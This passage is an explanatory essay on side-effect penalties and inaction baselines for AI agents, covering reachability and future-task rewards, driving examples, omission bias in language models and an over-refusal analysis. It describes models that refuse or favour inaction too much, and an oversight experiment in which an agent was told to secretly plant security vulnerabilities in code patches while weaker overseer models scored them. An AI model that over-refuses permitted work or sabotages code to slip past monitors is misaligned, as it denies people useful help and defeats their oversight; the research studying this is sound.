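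So a reachability penalty can at least protect the wetland until somebody decides. It does much less for the snail. In the inaction baseline the snail is extinct, because it dies out if the agent does nothing. Letting it die therefore takes nothing away from the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline, and the penalty is zero. If half of the possible states contain living snails, saving them makes those states reachable again. A loss-only penalty ignores this gain, so the agent will save the snail only if its reward mentions snails. (With discounting, it even loses a little reward for the rescue, because states without snails are now a few steps further away.)

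With a symmetric penalty, the agent loses 5 for the rescue. Even if its reward counts the snail in full, making the rescue worth 4, rescuing scores −1, so the agent lets the snail die. The vase on the conveyor belt is a smaller version of the same case. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, a symmetric penalty with the inaction baseline always reduced the agent's reward for taking the vase off the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts doesn't help, since the snail dies in the simulated future where the agent does nothing.

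A starting-state baseline treats the two losses alike. The wetland and the snail both exist when the agent starts, so the agent loses 5 if it clears the wetland and 5 if it lets the snail die. Giving up 1 to save the snail is therefore worthwhile, even if the snail isn't part of the reward. This baseline is the best of the three if we consider only option value. Researchers abandoned it because it also penalized agents when people ate their sushi, which gave the agents a reason to take the sushi away.

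### Rewarding an agent for possible future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, approaches the same conflict from the opposite direction, starting with why side effects matter and without assuming a baseline. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna explained that breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want the agent to put flowers in it. If people were going to throw the room away once the agent had crossed it, the broken vase wouldn't matter.

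The method therefore adds an auxiliary reward for being able to complete tasks that nobody has yet assigned:

r_aux(s) = β·D(s)·Σᵢ F(i)·Vᵢ(s)

Each possible future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, which Krakovna and colleagues set equal for all tasks. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s, which is γⁿ if it is n steps away, where γ is the discount factor. D(s) is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step. The parameter β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. If β is too high, the agent won't break an egg to make an omelette, because a later task might require the egg.

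The sum in this formula is close to the first term in Fisher's, though Krakovna and colleagues arrive at it without the economics. Each Vᵢ is the best the agent can do once it knows its task, and the sum is the average over tasks. Suppose there are only two tasks, one of which requires an intact vase and the other a broken one. If the vase is intact, the agent can wait to learn its task and then do it, so it succeeds every time (ignoring the few steps it takes to break a vase). If it had to commit to one task beforehand, it would succeed half the time. The option value of the intact vase is the difference, 0.5. Once the vase is broken, the agent succeeds half the time, whether or not it learns its task first.

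An agent with this reward has a reason to save the snail, since some future tasks may involve snails. It also has a reason to take the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a world of two states. At first the dish is uneaten, and by default it becomes eaten, which is permanent. (They use abstract states, but the sushi fits.) From the uneaten state the agent could still reach either goal, while from the eaten state it could reach only one. They show that preventing the change pays whenever

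F(uneaten) > (1 − γ)·F(eaten)

With γ at 0.99, the agent has a reason to interfere unless tasks that need an eaten dish are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one. When all tasks are equally likely, it always prefers to keep the dish.

The sushi and the snail are equivalent in this model because each exists now and will be gone for good if the agent does nothing. Under the paper's definition, rescuing either one is interference, since it doesn't serve the agent's task.

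To prevent interference, Krakovna and colleagues bring the baseline back. They imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far and now starts on the same future task from the baseline state. The real agent receives the future reward only when both have reached the goal, so whichever arrives first has to wait. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the imaginary one needs 7, the task counts as 7 steps away. If the imaginary agent can never get there, because someone has eaten the dish or the snail is extinct, the task counts for nothing. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the value of a task becomes

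min(γⁿ, γᵐ) = γᵐ − max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0)

where n is the real agent's distance from the goal and m is the imaginary agent's. With a plain inaction baseline, the real agent can't influence m. All it can do is reduce the second term, which is the loss-only relative reachability penalty for that state. The two methods therefore create the same incentives, and both are indifferent to the extinction of the snail.

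### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small gridworlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In another, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, while a slightly longer path keeps it movable. Two others are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent can reach coins faster by pushing boxes against walls. The researchers compared the future-task reward with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state, and with no auxiliary reward at all. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

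| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state worked only in the vase world. In the other worlds, completing the task made that state unreachable (a coin disappears when the agent collects it), so the agent lost no further reward by being careless with the boxes. The future-task reward still depended on whether the agent could move a box again or had left it in a corner. The neural-network version was less reliable, but it could handle the largest world.

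The baseline made no difference to these results, because nothing in these four worlds changes unless the agent changes it. It mattered only in the sushi world, where it stopped the agent from taking the dish. The experiments thus include a default event that the agent should allow but none that it should prevent. Putting the snail on the belt in the sushi world would have produced the same numbers, but readers would have counted the result as a failure.

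The proof that the baseline removes interference covers only deterministic worlds. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who enters a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in the one case in ten where the vase will fall, and should not break the vase itself in the other nine. The baseline therefore has to be what would have happened on that particular occasion, not an average over all occasions. In a simulation, the designer can fix the random numbers and replay the episode without the agent. Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that she had found no satisfying equivalent for the real world, which also has the chance events that make delay valuable.

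### Is the baseline there to protect options?

Option value gives the agent a reason to care about future tasks, but no reason to stop caring about a task once the default course would rule it out. The snail's possible value as a medicine is the same whether a bulldozer or a fungus kills it. In the interview, Krakovna gives a different reason for the baseline, saying that if options disappear in some way that the agent didn't cause, "then we still want to allow that to happen". This is a claim about responsibility, and someone can accept it while admitting that the loss is permanent and the agent could easily have prevented it.

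Preserving option value sometimes requires an agent to depart from the default course. A defender of the inaction baseline might argue that an agent that leaves the default alone lets people decide whether to order a rescue, whereas one that acts on its own initiative takes that decision away from them. That is reasonable for a river that will still be there next year. It fails for the snail, because people could still let the species die out after a rescue this year, but without one it would be extinct before they could decide.

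The sushi is different because the customer kept it in order to eat it. An option has value only because someone may use it. The town, for example, waits for the survey so that it can clear the wetland if the results are favorable. An agent that prevented every irreversible event would preserve choices that nobody could ever make. The method can't account for this because it counts the agent's own ability to reach states and gives a state with sushi the same weight as one with snails.

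Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities of future tasks from human feedback. With suitable weights, the agent could tell the two cases apart even without a baseline. With γ at 0.99, their inequality requires tasks that need the uneaten dish to have less than a hundredth of the weight of tasks that need it eaten. Tasks that involve living snails could keep a normal weight. It would be hard for the designer to obtain such weights for everything that might disappear while the agent was working, and an error of a few percentage points could lead the agent to take someone's food.

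Krakovna seems willing to accept some of this work. She told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss may be serious if it is special in some way, and counting reachable states won't distinguish the two cases.

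Until designers have such weights, the baseline is an easy way to keep agents from interfering with people, but it ignores losses that nobody wants. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who else is looking after the snail. An agent that does nothing may do no harm if a conservation agency has people watching the snail. But if the agency has sent those people home because it expects the agent to do their job, it is much harder to argue that the agent's inaction played no part in the extinction.

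## What counts as doing nothing when people rely on an agent

If the conservation agency had never acquired an agent, it would not have sent its staff home, and the snails would survive. So if the agent sits idle while the snails die out, whether it has had an impact depends on what "doing nothing" means.

### Four meanings of inaction

"Doing nothing" can mean that nobody ever deployed the agent, or that someone switches it off now, when people may already rely on it. It can also mean a no-op, where the agent stays in service but for one step has no more effect than if it were off. Some researchers would instead use a safe routine, such as keeping a car on the road. These four meanings lead to different results in the case of the snails.

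| What "doing nothing" means | What the staff do | What happens to the snails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | Keep watch | They survive |
| Someone switches the agent off now | Return, if they notice in time | They may survive |
| The agent takes a no-op at every step | Stay at home, because the agent seems to be on duty | They die out |
| The agent follows a safe routine, such as phoning the staff when it sees a sick snail | Return after the call | They survive |

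The idle agent loses no reward if the baseline is a run of no-ops, because its behaviour matches the baseline. If the baseline is instead a world without the agent, the extinction counts as a loss, so even a loss-only penalty applies. Krakovna's comparison of doing nothing with never having been deployed works as long as other people would behave the same way in both cases. Here they would not, because the agency has handed the job over to the agent.

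However, a baseline without the agent makes the agent answerable for other people's decisions. The agency might have sent its staff home anyway to save money, and after ten years nobody could say what the staff would have been doing. This matters less if people only want a rough standard for judging the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the baseline in this way. Its model describes the world without the agent by a separate set of probabilities, which include whatever people would go on doing and need not match any action open to the agent. Let V∅ be the value of that world and V⊥ the value of an outcome unrelated to what people want. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

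V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the paper's small grid, where these values are about 7.8 and 0, performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it is worth 3.9 or less. A robot that only breaks a vase ends up slightly below V∅, so it is harmful but hardly catastrophic. By this standard, the idle agent did harm, because the snails would have been better off if the agency had never acquired the agent.

### Doing nothing at the wheel

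The four meanings also lead to different outcomes in a moving car, which keeps moving when the driver stops acting. Lindner and colleagues describe a case where an agent has just taken over a moving car from a human driver. A run of no-ops ends in a crash, but in a world without the agent the human would still be driving. A single no-op may be harmless, since the car only coasts for a fraction of a second, but an inaction rollout continues the no-ops until the car leaves the road.

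A crash in the baseline can hide smaller kinds of damage. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road with a cup of coffee in the car. At any moment, a no-op would lead to a crash, which would spill the coffee. If the agent spills the coffee itself, it loses no reward, because the penalty is based on comparing two futures that both contain a crash and spilled coffee. If the baseline were a car that followed the road, the coffee would still be in the cup, and the agent would lose reward for spilling it.

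In Krakovna's accelerating car example, posted under the name Vika, the agent itself makes doing nothing dangerous. It earns a reward for driving from A to B along a straight road, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. With a stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent loses reward for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, and it doesn't regain that reward if it later stops.

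Suppose that arriving is worth 10 and that the difference between a living and a dead pedestrian counts as a deviation with a penalty of 6. These invented numbers ignore the change in the car's own position. By the time the agent reaches the light, the collision is part of the baseline, so driving on adds no further penalty, while stopping adds another 6 if the penalty is symmetric.

| Baseline and penalty | Score for driving on | Score for stopping |
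| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise inaction, symmetric | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 |
| Stepwise inaction, loss-only | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Inaction since the start | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 |

The agent with the symmetric penalty has a reason to hit the pedestrian, while the agent with the loss-only penalty has no reason to stop and will drive on if it is in any hurry. The plain inaction baseline works well here because the car was parked at A when the agent started, so the pedestrian would have crossed safely if the agent had done nothing.

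### Who decides what is safe?

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default than a no-op, but they warn that such a default can be hard to define without reference to the task. This is partly because the designer has to say which outcomes are worse than others, a judgement Krakovna wanted designers to be able to avoid. Following the road seems safe because people already think that a crash is worse than a journey without one. Driving onto the verge may be safer if the road is flooded, but not if children are sitting on the verge.

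Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe. They note that this takes time and isn't always possible, and they think researchers must solve the problem before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. The necessary judgements may be manageable for driving, because traffic law already records much of what people expect of a careful driver. A designer can rely on it without working out everything people value. No similar code exists for an agent that can do any job in an office.

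Commenters on Krakovna's post disagreed about how much of this judgement the rest of the penalty could supply. Stuart Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs information about what things are, because a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon's taking off from the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure can distinguish these cases, since hitting the pedestrian removes more options. Koen Holtman asked about an agent that has to choose between driving over one human, several pigeons or several cats. He doubted that a count of lost options would match people's views about how much each of these lives matters. Krakovna agreed that designers probably need some such knowledge, though she thought an agent might learn much of it by observing the world.

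A good routine also sets a higher standard than inaction does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes this point about one definition of reward hacking (scoring well on the specified reward while doing badly by the true one). The definition judges an agent against a chosen reference policy, and if that policy is very good, the agent can do worse than it and still do good. If the agent in the snail example treats the sick snails less skilfully than the staff would, it falls short of the safe routine, but more snails survive than if it had done nothing.

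### When a language model does nothing

Developers can turn a language model, which is trained to produce text, into an agent by letting it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An empty reply might be the agent's closest equivalent to a no-op, but in practice the agent does nothing by refusing a request, stopping partway through a job or asking someone what to do.

Refusing, stopping and asking have different consequences. Suppose a patient asks a model late at night whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it refuses to answer. Without the model, the patient might have phoned a pharmacist that afternoon. The refusal may also lead the patient to think the combination is dangerous. Or suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another. If it stops before the first record, nothing changes, but if it stops halfway, neither database is complete.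 Asking keeps the decision with a person, if someone is there to answer.

Anthropic addresses these choices in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the language model should behave. The January 2026 version treats excessive caution as a real problem, alongside doing harm, and says that refusing is not automatically safe. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions limit what Claude itself may do but don't require it to stop other people from doing the same things, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing.

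Under the constitution, doing nothing therefore always complies with the absolute prohibitions, much as it incurs no penalty under an inaction baseline, but it can be a failure in everything else. On long tasks, the constitution recommends special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. But it also says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, and it suggests that Claude find a way to ask while continuing with other work, or make choices that people can easily reverse.

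### Omission bias in language models

A model may not strike the right balance even when a document describes it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models favour inaction more than people do. In their first study, they compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, while others set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. The models either advised a person or answered as a person would. They were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

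The models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants and, unlike them, also tended to answer "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both means staying in the first case and leaving in the second, so a preference for "no" can work against a preference for inaction.

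*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the research to 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit and injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. As in the story of the poisoned water, both versions have the same two possible outcomes, but they differ in which one requires the driver to act.

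Someone who wants the deer to die quickly answers "yes" and then "no", and someone who wants it to live answers "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs in each category for the eight models in their main comparison.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent about the outcome |
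| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |

The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the least omission bias but by far the most action bias, so it was less consistent than two of the models with more omission bias. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and they differ so much that their average is a poor guide to the models people use now.

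The rates also overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose the 218 pairs because a language model gave conflicting answers to them when playing five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian or a Kantian. The eight models showed omission bias about 30% of the time on average on those pairs, compared with about 12% on pairs the researchers left out.

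A more serious weakness of the design is that "no" means leaving things alone in both questions. A model with a habit of answering "no" therefore gets the same score as a model that prefers inaction. Cheung and colleagues had found such a habit, so OMIT may partly measure a tendency to say "no" rather than a preference for inaction. Researchers could separate the two by adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", to which "yes" means inaction. Another reason to vary the wording is that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements, as Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*.

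Two "no" answers can also follow from a principle, and Lee and colleagues say that their score doesn't imply that acting is better than not acting. The driver might think that the decision belongs to the friend, who knows about deer, and refuse to interfere either way. This justification is weaker when someone has asked for advice. In their surgery example, a model with omission bias recommends going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but advises against arranging one that isn't, although the patient's condition and the risks are the same. The patient has asked for a medical opinion, and whether the operation is already scheduled is no evidence about whether it will help.

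### Does the bias come from training?

Cheung and colleagues suspect that these biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only the initial training on large amounts of text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases.

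If people's writing were the source of the bias, the version trained only on text should have shown it too. The comparison covers only one family of models, though, and doesn't show which part of chatbot training is responsible. Raters may have preferred cautious replies, or training a model to refuse dangerous requests may have made it more likely to answer "no" to harmless ones. Lee and colleagues did not test the effect of training, and they name it as the next step.

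Lee and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce the bias without retraining. Asking a model to reason step by step or to state a moral principle first reduced omission bias on average. Both instructions also increased action bias, so some of the improvement was only a change from one bias to the other. A third instruction, which resembled a reversal test, told the model to imagine the question with the opposite default. This increased omission bias on average. Lee and colleagues think a model may first lean towards inaction and then use its reasoning to defend that choice. The model also had to imagine the other version without seeing it, whereas a person who takes Bostrom and Ord's test has to answer both questions and can notice if the answers conflict.

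### A penalty that adjusts itself

A developer can also control an agent's caution from outside. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts attainable utility for this purpose. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for how well it would do the task. Several weaker models, called overseers, also score the actions. One of the actions is the baseline action a₀, which is supposed to be safe. The penalty for an action a in state s is

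Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. After each action, someone or something has to report the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case. The system then changes the weight of the penalty:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of violations the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions offset one violation. The paper proves that the average rate of violations eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

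In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a security vulnerability that the researchers had secretly told the agent to plant. The baseline action was the quickest patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, read every patch along with four random files from the same project.

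| Setting | Problems where the chosen patch had a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the quickest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to each target even though the overseers were weaker than the agent and had no information about what to look for. Always taking the most thorough patch solved 17 more problems per hundred than always taking the quickest, but at a target of 5% the system's caution preserved only 2.3 of those 17. This may be partly because the penalty is symmetric. If an overseer scores the quickest patch 0.5, a patch scored 0.9 incurs the same penalty as one scored 0.1.

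The method's proof also assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, which was true of the quickest patches by design. If a developer used the method in a car and made releasing the controls the baseline action, each crash would raise λ and make the agent more likely to release the controls again. The paper says that choosing a baseline can be difficult, but reports that four choices all gave violation rates within 1.1 percentage points of the target.

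A second experiment used text adventure games in which players face ethical choices. No action in these games meant doing nothing, so the researchers used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They counted a violation as a loss only if the agent could have avoided it. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With the penalty and a target rate of 15%, the agent committed violations at a rate of 12.7% and earned 55.5, so the penalty did not reduce the reward. An agent that always chose the baseline action earned only 35.0. This baseline is closer to a safe routine than to inaction, and someone must define beforehand what counts as a violation.

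### Would more refusals be worse, and would fewer?

A developer who sets the target at 5% presumably thinks that both 1% and 10% would be worse. We can apply the reversal test to that choice using the results of the patch experiment. Suppose a solved problem counts as a gain of 1 and a planted vulnerability as a loss of v. For every hundred problems, raising the target from 5% to 10% solves 1.0 more and lets through 4.7 more vulnerabilities, which makes things worse if v is above about 0.21. Lowering it to 1% stops 3.7 more vulnerabilities but leaves 1.3 more problems unsolved, which makes things worse if v is below about 0.35.

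A developer can therefore defend 5% against both neighbouring settings only by claiming that a vulnerability is between about a fifth and a third as bad as a solved problem is good. That seems much too low for most software. Anyone who thinks that one vulnerability cancels out one solved problem should always take the quickest patch. (These ratios are rough, since one percentage point is only three problems, and few real agents have a saboteur writing their instructions half the time.)

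The test applies to refusals in the same way. Anyone who agrees with Anthropic that some requests deserve a refusal and that excessive caution has downsides will probably think a model could refuse too much or too little, but that doesn't show the present rate is about right. To defend the present rate, a developer needs to know what would happen if the model refused slightly more or slightly fewer borderline requests.

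Suppose a useful answer has a value of 1 and a harmful one has a value of -30. Among the 100 most suspicious requests that a model now answers, 2 lead to harm. Refusing all 100 would prevent a loss of 60 but give up 98 useful answers. Among the 100 least suspicious requests that it now refuses, 5 would lead to harm. Answering those would provide 95 useful answers but cause a loss of 150. Both changes would make things worse, so the developer passes the reversal test. If each harmful answer had a value of -100 instead, the model should refuse more. The acceptable refusal rate therefore depends on how much harm a bad answer does. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, a developer may well want an agent with access to computer systems to stop more readily than a chatbot.

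A developer without such figures might reply that the company chose the refusal rate during training, so it would be no coincidence if the rate were about right. The findings of Cheung and colleagues weaken this reply, because if chatbot training makes models favour "no" as a by-product, nobody chose that part of the rate. A developer might also reject both a higher and a lower rate and still improve the model by teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which would reduce both kinds of mistake.

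Wrongly refusing also leaves less evidence than wrongly helping. Investigators may trace harm back to an answer that helped someone cause it. But when a model refuses to tell a patient whether two medicines are safe together, the developer's records contain only the refusal, not whether the patient phoned an emergency line, guessed, or went without the medicine until morning.
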